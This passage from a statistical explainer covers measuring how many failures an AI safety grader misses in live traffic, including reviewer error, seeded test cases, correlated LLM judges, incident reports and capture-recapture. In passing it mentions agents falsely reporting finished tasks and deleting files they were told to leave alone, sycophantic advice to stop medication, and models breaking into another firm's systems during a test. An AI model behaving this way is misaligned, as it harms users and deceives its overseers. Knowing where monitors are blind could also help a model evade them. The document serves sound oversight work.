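The developer can narrow some gaps, depending on their cause. To cover conversations that are later deleted, it can sample them as they take place and keep the selected ones until someone has reviewed them, if the law and its privacy terms permit. A business customer could review a random sample of its own traffic and return only the counts for each stratum. With zero-retention traffic, the grader can still run before the text disappears, and the developer may be able to keep the scores. It could then apply the residual rates it measured at the same scores in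 readable traffic. This assumes that a given score corresponds to the same risk in both kinds of traffic, which nobody can check without the text. The assumption may be false if, for example, the zero-retention customers are mostly hospitals or security firms.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, leave the largest gap. When other people run such a model on their own computers, the developer has no logs to sample and doesn't know how many conversations there were. A company that hosts the model could apply the whole procedure to its own traffic, but its results would not cover private copies. Developers should publish the share of each model's traffic that their sampling frame covers alongside the miss rate, but they cannot calculate that share for open-weight models.

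## Errors made by the reviewers who check the sample

Most of the calculations so far assume the reviewers' verdicts are correct. When failures are rare, even a reviewer who is right 99.9% of the time can make the estimated failure rate far too high, because nearly every conversation in the sample is clean and the reviewer could wrongly mark any of them as a failure.

In the running example, a random sample of 298,500 unflagged conversations contains about 3 misses. If reviewers recognise all 3 but also mark 0.1% of the clean conversations as failures, they add about 299 false positives and report 302 misses. Scaling up to the week's 9,950,000 unflagged conversations gives an estimate of about 10,000 misses and a miss rate of 92%, compared with a true rate of 10%.

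Overlooked failures do much less damage. If reviewers produce no false positives but overlook one miss in five, the developer will estimate 80 misses instead of 100, for a miss rate of 8% instead of 10%. Dobi and colleagues work out the general relationship in a sensitivity analysis of Pinterest's measurements. Write r for the true residual rate, Se for the share of failures that reviewers recognise (their sensitivity) and f for the share of clean items that they wrongly mark as failures. Then:

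- relative error of the estimate ≈ f/r − (1 − Se + f)

Missed failures can lower the estimated failure rate by at most 100%, but false positives can raise it by any proportion, because the relative error they add is roughly the false positive rate divided by the true failure rate. If reviewers catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 0.1% of clean conversations, the estimate is 90% too high when 1 conversation in 1,000 is a failure, and about 100 times the true rate when 1 in 99,500 is. At the lower failure rate, reviewers could wrongly flag only about one clean conversation in a million to keep false positives from adding more than 10% to the estimate.

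Human reviewers are probably nowhere near that. Pinterest tested reviewers on items labeled by experts and found that a majority vote of three had a false-positive rate 1.9 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's, so single reviewers must have wrongly flagged at least 1.9% of the clean items. Such test sets usually contain more borderline content than ordinary traffic, so the rate for random conversations is presumably lower.

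### Adjudication by experts

The usual remedy is two-stage review, in which ordinary reviewers read the whole sample and experts then read everything the reviewers marked as a failure. Only the cases the experts uphold count as confirmed misses. In the example, the experts read 302 conversations, about 0.1% of the sample.

Even if the experts reject 99% of the false positives, about 3 remain alongside the 3 real misses, so the estimate is still twice as high as it should be. A second expert would remove nearly all of those 3 if the two experts made independent mistakes. But Dobi and colleagues report that false positives at Pinterest are rarely harmless content and typically lie close to the policy line. Two experts may misread an ambiguous clause in the same way, in which case someone needs to clarify the policy.

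Adjudication also can't recover a failure that the first reviewer passed, because the experts never see it. If the first reviewers recognise 70% of failures, the experts receive about 2 of the 3 misses. This is partial verification again, with the first reviewers in the grader's place. The experts could recheck a random sample of the conversations that the reviewers passed, but only one or so of those roughly 298,200 conversations is a failure, so they would have to read nearly all of them to find it.

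### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the developer knows how often reviewers make each kind of mistake, it can correct the total without knowing which verdicts were wrong. Rogan and Gladen published the standard formula in 1978, for medical tests. Let a be the share of sampled items that reviewers mark as failures. Some of these are real failures that they recognised and the rest are clean items that they condemned:

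- a = Se × r + f × (1 − r)
- a − f = r × (Se − f)
- r = (a − f) / (Se − f)

In the example, a is 0.101%, f is 0.1% and Se is 100%, and the formula gives back the true residual rate of 1 in 99,500. But the answer depends on the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in either one is enough to spoil it. The variance shows how badly:

- variance of r ≈ [a(1 − a)/n + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − r)² × f(1 − f)/m₀] / (Se − f)²

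n is the number of items in the main sample, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of known failures and known clean items that the developer used to measure the reviewers. The three terms in square brackets account for random variation in the main sample, the measured sensitivity and the measured false-positive rate.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a survey in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave a false positive for 1 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. About 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, because the validation study had only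 32 uninfected people.

In the running example, misses are so rare that the correction is practically useless. Even if the developer knew f exactly, chance would make the count of 302 vary with a standard deviation of about 17. After correction, the 95% interval for the number of misses in the sample runs from −31 to 37. The upper end corresponds to about 1,200 misses in the week and a miss rate of 58%. The developer also has to measure f. To get the standard error of f down to the size of the residual rate, it would need about 9.9 million conversations that it knows to be clean, which is nearly as many as the week's unflagged conversations.

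A negative estimate can arise by chance whenever f is close to a. According to Edwards and colleagues, it can also mean that the assumed error rates are wrong, perhaps because the validation data came from a different population. The correction also fails when Se is close to f, because reviewers who flag clean items as often as real failures provide no information. In a simulation by Indeed of classifiers at a true prevalence of 30%, the estimates stayed close to the truth when Se − f was 0.8 but were much more scattered when it was 0.1, even with 1,000 validation labels. A large Se − f does not help when failures are very rare, though, as in the running example, where it is 0.999.

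The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate is also unreliable. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's interval is known to perform poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. As one alternative, Edwards and colleagues suggest a bootstrap that resamples both the main sample and the validation data.

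Reviewers' error rates can also differ between strata. Suppose that reviewers recognise 90% of the misses that the grader scored as risky, but only 40% of those it scored as safe. In the earlier example of a new attack, a week had 80 misses in the top-scoring stratum and 2,000 in the rest. Reviewers would recognise the equivalent of 72 and 800, or 872 in total. A developer who had measured the reviewers' sensitivity only on obvious failures would divide 872 by 90% and estimate 969 misses and a miss rate of 52%, when the true rate was 70%. Dividing each stratum's count by the sensitivity for that stratum would give the correct rate.

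Dobi and colleagues measure the error rates of Pinterest's labelling model on a random subsample drawn with the same probabilities as the main sample. This works well for measuring false positives, but where failures are as rare as 1 in 99,500, the subsample would contain too few failures to measure sensitivity.

Pinterest applies the correction only when f exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change the system is meant to detect. In the running example f is 99% of the measured rate, so the rule applies, but the corrected figure is too imprecise to use. The rule is more useful here as a warning about the uncorrected figure. The developer should first remove false positives through adjudication. Once f is close to zero, the formula reduces to r = a/Se, and the developer needs to know only the reviewers' sensitivity.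 With 3 confirmed misses and a sensitivity of 70%, the estimate is about 143 misses for the week and a miss rate of 14%.

### The low-prevalence effect

Reviewers' sensitivity is probably not high, because people overlook things more often when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects. They overlooked 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a similar experiment with X-ray images of luggage, in which volunteers overlooked about 20% of guns and knives at a prevalence of 50% and about 40% of the same objects at 2%.

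Rarity affects experts too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast-screening work. They spread these over nine months, so that the share of cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing that it was an experiment, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The clinic and the experiment differed in more than prevalence, but one would expect radiologists to try harder with real patients, which should have reduced misses in the clinic.

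Unflagged failures are far rarer than the targets in any of these experiments. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) comes closest, using data from millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security. The detection rate fell roughly linearly as the logarithm of an item's frequency decreased. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches but only 27% of those in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Even 0.15% is about 150 times the residual rate in the running example.

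*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The effect was stronger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. It may be somewhat exaggerated, since small studies tended to report larger effects.

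These experiments all used images. Nobody seems to have measured the effect in people who review chat transcripts, and it could even reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback and, as one category became rarer, began to include more doubtful cases in it. Judging whether a borderline answer breaks a policy is arguably more like sorting than like searching for a gun, and reviewers of live traffic seldom get immediate feedback. Reviewing a long agent transcript, where one harmful command may be hidden among hundreds of harmless ones, is more like searching. Reviewers could therefore miss failures in long transcripts and wrongly flag acceptable answers in short ones.

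Reviewers' errors also depend on how precisely they know what they are looking for. In *How did I miss that?*, people searched for specific objects and broad categories of object at the same time. When the category targets were rarer than the specific ones, people missed 37.5% of the category targets and 5% of the specific ones. Reviewers checking for "dangerous instructions" are also searching for a broad category, so they may miss rare violations too.

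### Seeding the queue with known failures

A developer can measure what share of failures reviewers recognise by adding known failures, called seeds, to the review queue without telling the reviewers which they are. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely use inserted cases too. If reviewers recognise 800 out of 1,000 seeds, their sensitivity is about 80%, give or take 2.5 points. With 100 seeds, the margin is about 8 points. The developer removes the seeds before counting the failures that the automated graders missed.

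Seeded cases have to look like ordinary traffic. Evans and colleagues gave each inserted case a fictitious name, date of birth and record number, and told radiologists that a case was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it. None of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case.

Adding 1,000 seeds to the sample of 298,500 would also raise the share of failures in the queue from 1 in 99,500 to about 1 in 300, which may make reviewers more alert. That would help, but the measured sensitivity would then apply only to queues with a similar number of seeds. A developer who measures reviewers' sensitivity in one seeded week and then stops seeding will probably overestimate their sensitivity in later weeks.

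The greatest weakness of seeding the review queue with known failures is that they may be easier to recognise than real misses. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a rare T or O among similar letters. They added extra trials that always contained a target, and told the students afterwards where it was. Students got better at finding the letters that appeared in the extra trials, but when those trials all contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking in a follow-up experiment suggested that the extra trials drew students' attention to shapes resembling the frequent target. If a developer seeds the queue only with weapons instructions, reviewers may get better at noticing those but no better at noticing an agent that quietly deletes files.

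Confirmed misses from earlier weeks make better seeds than failures that the grader caught, because one check has already missed them. But seeds, like the failures written to test graders, only cover known kinds of failure, so the measured sensitivity is likely to overstate how often reviewers catch new kinds.

Seeds are more useful for measuring reviewers than for improving them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images. Double reading works best when reviewers miss failures by chance. If two reviewers each miss 30% of failures this way, they will both miss only 9%. *Errors in visual search* found that chance explains nearly all misses only when targets are clearly visible. People missed more of the hard-to-see targets consistently rather than by chance, and a second reader recovers fewer of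 those.

### Using a language model as the reviewer

Using a second language model to review the sample would avoid some of these problems. The rarity of failures in the queue does not affect a model that judges each conversation separately. Pinterest reports that model labels cost about 95% less than human ones and that its system labels about 100 times as many items. But quality varied between models. In one policy area, the share of violations recognised by Claude Opus 4.6 was 14 percentage points lower than a single human reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points higher. Newer models have since replaced both.

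The main concern is still that the second model may miss the same failures as the grader. Models learn from overlapping data, and models from the same developer may also share a base model and training methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. Using another company's best model may therefore reduce the overlap in errors less than expected.

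Studies of panels of model judges have put a number on the overlap. If k judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, together they provide about as much information as this many independent judges:

- effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, making them equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier models they tested, including models from different companies.

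A different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster "decision models" on scoring tasks. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, Jev, even when they were told not to read too literally, which was Jev's suspected weakness.

Suppose the grader and the second model each miss 100 of 1,000 failures. If their errors were independent, the second model would recognise 90 of the grader's 100 misses. If their errors on failures had a correlation of 0.39, it would recognise only about 55. A developer who had measured the second model's sensitivity as 90% on ordinary failures would divide 55 by 0.9 and conclude that the grader had missed 61 failures. The estimated miss rate would then be 6% instead of 10%. These figures are only an illustration, because the published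 correlations come from other tasks, but they show why the sensitivity of any reviewer, human or model, has to be measured on failures that the grader missed.

Model labels can reduce the number of human reviews needed. Prediction-powered inference, for example, combines many model labels with a few human ones. But such methods treat the human labels as correct, so the reviewers still need to be checked.

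### Blinding and agreement

Reviewers should judge each conversation before they see the grader's verdict, score or explanation. Someone who knows that the grader passed a conversation will expect to find nothing wrong, and may drop a correct suspicion after reading a persuasive explanation. Evans and colleagues cite a similar problem in studies that re-examine old mammograms to see whether a cancer was already visible. The estimated share of missed cancers ranges from 10% to 35%, depending in part on whether the reviewer knew about the later diagnosis.

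Experts who adjudicate should also judge each conversation without knowing the first reviewer's verdict. If their queue contains only conversations that a reviewer marked as failures, they can guess that verdict. The developer can prevent this by mixing in conversations that the first reviewers passed. Reviewers can read the grader's explanation after recording a verdict, as long as the log keeps both the original verdict and any change.

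Developers often measure reviewers' consistency by having two people judge the same items. When failures are rare, the percentage of items on which they agree is almost useless. Suppose two reviewers read all 298,500 conversations, both recognise the 3 misses, and each independently marks 0.1% of the clean ones as failures. They will agree on 99.8% of conversations, but on only about 3 of the roughly 600 that at least one of them marked as failures. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, would be about 0.01.

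Agreement between reviewers is more informative when reported for items that at least one reviewer marked as failures, or for a separate set with many seeded items and borderline cases. Even high agreement doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, because they may share the same training and blind spots.

### Failures that the transcript does not reveal

Some failures would escape even a perfect reader, because the transcript alone does not show that anything went wrong. Breast screening has a well-studied equivalent in "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose between screenings. Peeters, Verbeek and colleagues (1989), in *The occurrence of interval cancers in the Nijmegen screening programme*, reviewed the images for 158 of these. Technical faults or mistakes by the reader explained 26%. Another 58% had shown no suspicious signs at the previous screening, and 16% did not show up on a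 mammogram even at diagnosis. Better reading of the earlier images could have found about a quarter at most.

No comparable breakdown seems to exist for AI systems, but it is easy to think of failures that would look harmless in a transcript:

| Failure | Why the transcript looks clean | Evidence that could reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent falsely claims to have finished a task | Its closing message is plausible | Tool logs and the state of the files afterwards |
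| Code contains a hidden security flaw | The code looks ordinary and appears to work | Security tests or a specialist's review |
| Technical or medical advice is wrong but convincing | The reviewer lacks the expertise to notice | A specialist's judgement or the later outcome |
| A user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts | Each conversation is acceptable by itself | The account's other conversations |

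Tool logs are the easiest of these to use, because software can compare an agent's claims with the recorded commands and results in every run. Outcomes can expose errors that nobody could have recognised at the time, but they arrive late and are often unavailable to the developer. A bad outcome also doesn't prove a failure, since good advice sometimes turns out badly. Expert tests can settle hard cases, such as whether code leaks passwords, but they are slow and expensive.

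Developers can't afford to investigate a random sample of all traffic in this depth. If specialists fully examine 300 unflagged conversations and find nothing wrong, they can only conclude, by the rule of three, that the residual rate is below 1 in 100, which allows for up to 99,500 hidden failures that week. Developers will learn more by sampling from a smaller group where hidden failures are more likely and more harmful, such as agent runs that changed a live system, though the result then applies only to that group.

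Reading more transcripts does not reduce this error. If the example week had another 50 failures that neither the grader nor the reviewers could recognise, the true miss rate would be 14%, but the developer would still report 10% even after reading every conversation. Developers who publish a miss rate should therefore state whether reviewers had only the transcript or also had tool logs, outcomes and specialist tests.

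## Incident reports as evidence of missed failures

A user whose files have disappeared knows about a failure that a reviewer might never find in the transcript. Reports like hers take the developer little effort to collect, and they can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. But they come only from people who noticed a problem and chose to report it, so they are weak evidence of how common missed failures are.

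### From a complaint to a confirmed miss

Suppose a customer tells the developer that a coding agent deleted a folder of photographs after she had told it to leave the folder alone. Staff record what she saw, when it happened and which product she was using. They keep her original wording in case someone later reclassifies the report, and ask for evidence that the log may lack, such as a list of the missing files. An in-product report button saves much of this work because it can attach the conversation's identifier automatically.

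Next, staff look for duplicates. If the customer also posted a screenshot and 200 people forwarded it to the developer, the 201 reports count as one failure. If three other customers lost files in their own conversations, those are separate failures, even if they have the same cause. Linking duplicates is better than deleting them, because a duplicate may contain the detail that identifies the conversation.

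Staff then match the report to the logs. If the report has no identifier, they have to search by account, time and phrases from the screenshot. Some searches will fail because the user deleted the conversation, the log expired or the screenshot is fake. An unmatched report can still contribute to a signal, but nobody can tell whether it describes a failure that the automated grader missed.

Once they have the conversation, staff look up the score the grader gave it at the time, along with the grader's version, prompt and threshold. Running today's grader on the old text can give a different score. Suppose Tuesday's grader gave the conversation 0.31 against a threshold of 0.5, and on Thursday the developer installed a better grader that gives it 0.72. Staff who only reran the text would wrongly conclude that the grader had flagged it. Staff may also find that the grader timed out and never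 scored the conversation, or read only the last part of a long transcript. These are still misses, but a more accurate grader wouldn't have prevented them.

Finally, reviewers judge the conversation against the written policy without seeing the score, as they would for a random sample. They also have the customer's evidence, which may show that the agent deleted files it claimed to have moved. The verdict and the old label together determine the class:

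| Reviewers' verdict | Grader's label at the time | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | Unflagged | Confirmed miss |
| Failure | Flagged, but staff took no action | Flagged case nobody acted on |
| Not a failure | Either | No failure |
| Undecided, or no log | Either or unknown | Unresolved |

A case that the grader flagged but nobody acted on suggests a problem with staffing or priorities. If staff recorded it as a miss, engineers might retrain a grader that had worked correctly.

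Staff should also recheck cases of "no failure". In some, the customer misunderstood what happened, but in others the agent did something harmful that the policy doesn't mention. These harmful cases don't affect the miss rate, because the grader's job is only to enforce the written policy, but staff should still send them to whoever writes the policy.

### Who reports, and what they notice

Each group of reporters sees only some of a system's failures:

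| Source | Tends to notice | Tends to leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | Offensive, wrong or destructive behaviour that affects them | Forbidden help they asked for, and errors they can't recognise |
| Business customers | Repeated errors in one line of work | Incidents that would embarrass them |
| Employees | Misbehaviour by agents they use themselves | Uses unlike their own |
| Outside researchers | Weaknesses they can reproduce | How often these occur in ordinary use |
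| Victims who are not users | Fraud, harassment, intrusions | Which AI system was involved |
| Authorities | Severe harm, often months later | Anything minor |
| Journalists and social media | Vivid or funny failures | Dull failures that affect few people |

Public complaints can get a widespread failure fixed quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users began complaining that it encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue for collecting individual reports, but they note that the failure was easy to catch because the model's excessive flattery seemed to affect everybody, whatever they used ChatGPT for, and made entertaining screenshots.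 A model that gives bad advice about one uncommon medicine would attract far less attention.

Some of the gaps come from reporters' habits, and training can narrow them. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, updated a 2009 review that found a strong relationship between under-reporting and health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. A developer can teach its own employees what to report and how. It has much less influence over users, and almost none over people who don't know that an AI system was involved.

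### Why a count of reports is not a rate

If users report 4 confirmed misses one week and 8 the next, the grader may have got worse, but traffic may also have doubled, attackers may have been busier, or the developer may have made its report button easier to find. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, makes this point about public records of AI incidents. Calculating a rate requires dividing the count by the number of opportunities for harm, which nobody collects for most uses of AI. Self-driving cars are an exception, since regulators can calculate crashes per million miles.

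Even where the data exist, calculating a rate of harm requires choosing a denominator. For AI in hospitals, Santoro considers counting model outputs, decisions in which a clinician responded to a recommendation, or patient encounters in which an AI system was active. The same harms would produce a different rate with each. Developers of agents face a similar choice between tool calls, runs and users.

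AI developers know how much traffic they handled, but dividing 4 reported misses by 9,950,000 unflagged conversations gives only the rate of reported misses. To estimate all misses, the developer also needs to know what share of them people report:

- reported misses = all misses × share of misses reported

Four reports could come from 100 misses of which people reported 4%, or from 1,000 misses of which they reported 0.4%.

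In medicine, usually only a small share of adverse drug reactions is reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

A developer can't reliably use these figures to estimate misses from reports, because the figures vary widely and all come from studies of drugs. If people report 6% of misses, 4 reports imply about 67 misses. But reporting rates in the middle half of the studies run from 2% to 18%, so the same 4 reports could imply anywhere from about 22 to 200 misses. The rate for AI failures could be higher than for drugs, because a user can report one with a click, or much lower, because many of the people who see a failure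 wanted it.

People do not reliably report the worst cases either. Hazell and Shakir found that the median under-reporting rate in general practice was 80% for more serious drug reactions and 95% for all reactions. In hospitals, the rate for serious reactions was also 95%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away. Only 4% of the 674 cases over six years reached the national monitoring programme.

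The share of failures that people report also varies between types of harm, so even comparing two counts from the same system can mislead. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*, compared British reports of drug reactions with hospital records for 20 types of reaction. The number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of hospital records. A figure above 100% means that the hospital records were incomplete too. If a developer receives 20 reports of insults and 2 of faulty medical advice, the faulty advice may be more common.

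Pinterest estimates the prevalence of violations directly, from daily samples. Dobi and colleagues report that these estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports. They give no coefficient, and random variation could explain some of the weakness, since rare kinds of violation produce few reports. Even so, Pinterest could not have used report counts in place of sampling.

Publicity can also raise the number of reported incidents without any change in the underlying failures. Matias and Zhang (2026) recount in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's models broke into another AI company's systems during a security test in the summer of 2026, developers soon identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. A chart of incidents by date of discovery would show a sudden increase, although some of the incidents were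 older. Plotting reports by the date of the failure removes part of this effect, but not all of it, because people remember and report recent failures more readily than old ones.

### What reports achieved in the rotavirus case

A few reports can still start an investigation that leads to a product's withdrawal. In August 1998, US regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In earlier trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 others had developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel folds into another. The difference was not statistically significant, but the manufacturer listed the condition on the package insert as a possible reaction, and a federal advisory committee recommended watching for it after release.

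By 7 July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception after rotavirus vaccination. That month, the US CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* compared the reports with the number expected by chance. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by the start of June, so 14 to 16 infants would have developed the condition within a week of a dose even if the vaccine were harmless. The reports from that period included only 11 such infants.

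A simple comparison of rates showed no sign of a problem. But CDC knew that VAERS received only some of the cases, so the true number could have been substantially higher than expected. Also, 12 of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of vaccination. This timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because doctors are more likely to suspect a vaccine, and report the case, when the illness follows quickly.

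Investigators therefore turned to active surveillance. They searched hospital records at Kaiser Permanente, a health care provider in northern California, and found a rate of 314 cases per 100,000 infant-years in the week after vaccination, against 45 among unvaccinated infants. After adjustment for age, the risk was 5.7 times as high, but with only 3 cases among vaccinated infants, the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. Minnesota's records gave a similar rate of 292. The evidence was inconclusive, but the three sources agreed, and a delay would do little harm because the next rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country. CDC recommended postponing vaccination while it gathered more data.

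Two larger investigations then confirmed the risk of intussusception. According to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, the risk was 20 to 30 times the normal level in the two weeks after the first dose, adding one or two cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999, 14 months after its approval.

Reports to VAERS increased greatly after the July announcement, and *Intussusception among recipients of rotavirus vaccine* (2001) includes 98 confirmed cases received by the end of December. Of these infants, 60 had fallen ill within a week of a dose, compared with the 7 to 16 expected by chance. CDC had advised against further vaccination in July, so most of the new reports probably concerned infants who had fallen ill before then, and the rise from 15 cases to 98 would reflect better reporting of earlier cases.

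A developer can do the equivalent of searching Kaiser's records by randomly sampling the kind of traffic in which the reported misses occurred. If four customers report deleted files, reviewers can sample from the agent runs that deleted something, which is a much smaller set than all unflagged traffic.

### Disproportionality analysis

Regulators and operators of public databases often have many reports but no traffic totals. Drug safety analysts have the same problem, and they work around it by comparing reports with other reports. In a disproportionality analysis, they check whether one type of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one product. The same method works for versions of a model:

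| | Reports of this failure type | Other reports | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version A | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| All other versions | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

- PRR = (30 / 300) / (40 / 2,000) = 10% / 2% = 5

To get an interval, analysts work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error depends mostly on the smaller counts:

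- standard error of ln PRR = √(1/30 − 1/300 + 1/40 − 1/2,000) ≈ 0.233
- 95% interval = 5 × e^(±1.96 × 0.233), or 3.2 to 7.9

The excess is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. Chance could explain it if version A were new and had only 10 reports, one of them about this type of failure. The PRR would still be 5, but its interval would run from 0.8 to 33. An analyst who ranked every combination of version and failure type by PRR would find many combinations with only one report near the top.

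Shrinkage reduces this problem by pulling ratios that rest on little data towards 1. One simple method compares the observed number of reports, O, with the number expected, E, if the failure type had the same share of reports on every version. The analyst adds a half to both:

- shrunken ratio = (O + ½) / (E + ½)

The ratio falls only slightly, from 3.3 to 3.2, with 30 reports observed and 9.1 expected, but it falls from 4.9 to 2.1 with 1 observed and 0.2 expected. These ratios are lower than the PRR because the expected number is based on all reports, including those on version A. The World Health Organization's drug monitoring centre in Uppsala uses the logarithm of this ratio, which it calls the information component.

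Shrinkage doesn't solve the problem of testing many combinations at once. With 20 versions and 50 failure types, there are 1,000 ratios, and about 25 will have a 95% interval entirely above 1 by chance. Analysts usually treat a high ratio as a reason to read the reports behind it.

More data will not remove the biases. The PRR depends on the number of unrelated reports, so an outage can hide a real problem. If users of version A filed another 1,200 reports about an outage, the failure type's share of version A's reports would fall from 10% to 2% and the PRR from 5 to 1, even though the number of reports of that failure would still be 30. Publicity about version A could instead raise the PRR by prompting its users to report that type of failure.

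A version can also have a high PRR because its users report few problems of other kinds. Suppose version A handled 3 million of the period's 10 million conversations. Users then reported this failure type 10 times per million conversations on version A and 5.7 times per million on the others, a ratio of only 1.75. Much of the PRR of 5 arose because version A's users reported fewer other problems per conversation. A developer that knows its traffic should also calculate these rates, although they still depend on how willing each version's users are to report.

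None of these ratios directly measures how well the grader works. A model version may produce a certain failure more often while the grader still catches 90% of cases. To look for a weakness in the grader, the developer should run the analysis on confirmed misses and compare grader versions, languages or types of customer.

### Estimating all failures from flags and reports

A developer can estimate the grader's miss rate by checking how many of the reported failures the grader had flagged. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

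In the running example, the grader catches 900 failures in a week. Suppose users report 40 failures from the same week, and staff find that the grader had flagged 36 of them. Write C for the failures that the grader caught, R for the reported failures, B for those on both lists and N for the unknown total. If reporting a failure is equally likely whether or not the grader flagged it, the reported failures are a fair sample of all failures, so the grader should have flagged about the same share of each:

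- B / R ≈ C / N
- N ≈ C × R / B = 900 × 40 / 36 = 1,000

The estimate is 1,000 failures, of which the grader missed 100, for a miss rate of 10%. With only 40 reports, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 3% to 24%. That is still fairly precise for so few reports, given that a random sample of unflagged traffic needed about 995,000 reviews to give an interval from 5% to 17%.

The method is so cheap because it relies on an assumption that is often false. Suppose the developer blocks most of the outputs that the grader flags. Users never see the blocked outputs, so they can't report them. If 40 reports arrive in such a week and the grader had flagged only 10 of the failures, the formula gives

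- N ≈ 900 × 40 / 10 = 3,600

The estimated number of misses is now 2,700 and the miss rate 75%, although the true figures are still 100 and 10%.

A little algebra shows how large the error is in general. Let a be the share of caught failures that people report and b the share of misses that they report. On average, B is then a × C, and the reports that are not on the grader's list number b × M, where M is the true number of misses. Substituting these into the formula gives approximately:

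- estimated misses = true misses × b / a

In the first case, users reported 36 of 900 caught failures and 4 of 100 misses. Both shares are 4%, so the estimate is correct. With blocking, they reported 10 of 900 caught failures (1.1%) and 30 of 100 misses (30%). The second share is 27 times the first, so the estimate is 27 times the true value.

The developer can correct for blocking because it knows which outputs it blocked. Suppose it blocked 867 of the 900 caught failures and let 33 through, perhaps because they scored high enough to be flagged but not blocked. Among failures that reached users, the grader caught 33, users reported 40, and 10 are on both lists. The formula gives 132 failures, 99 of which the grader missed. Adding the 867 blocked failures brings the total back to about 1,000.

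Bias in the other direction is harder to correct. Some failures are obvious, so both the grader and users tend to notice them, while subtle ones escape both. Suppose half of the 1,000 failures are obvious and half are subtle:

| | Failures | Caught | Reported | Reported and caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obvious | 500 | 500 | 35 | 35 |
| Subtle | 500 | 400 | 5 | 4 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 40 | 39 |

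The formula now gives 900 × 40 / 39, or about 923 failures and 23 misses, for a miss rate of 2.5%. The true rate is still 10%. Within each group, users report the same share of failures whether or not the grader catches them (1% for subtle failures), so the bias comes only from mixing the two groups.

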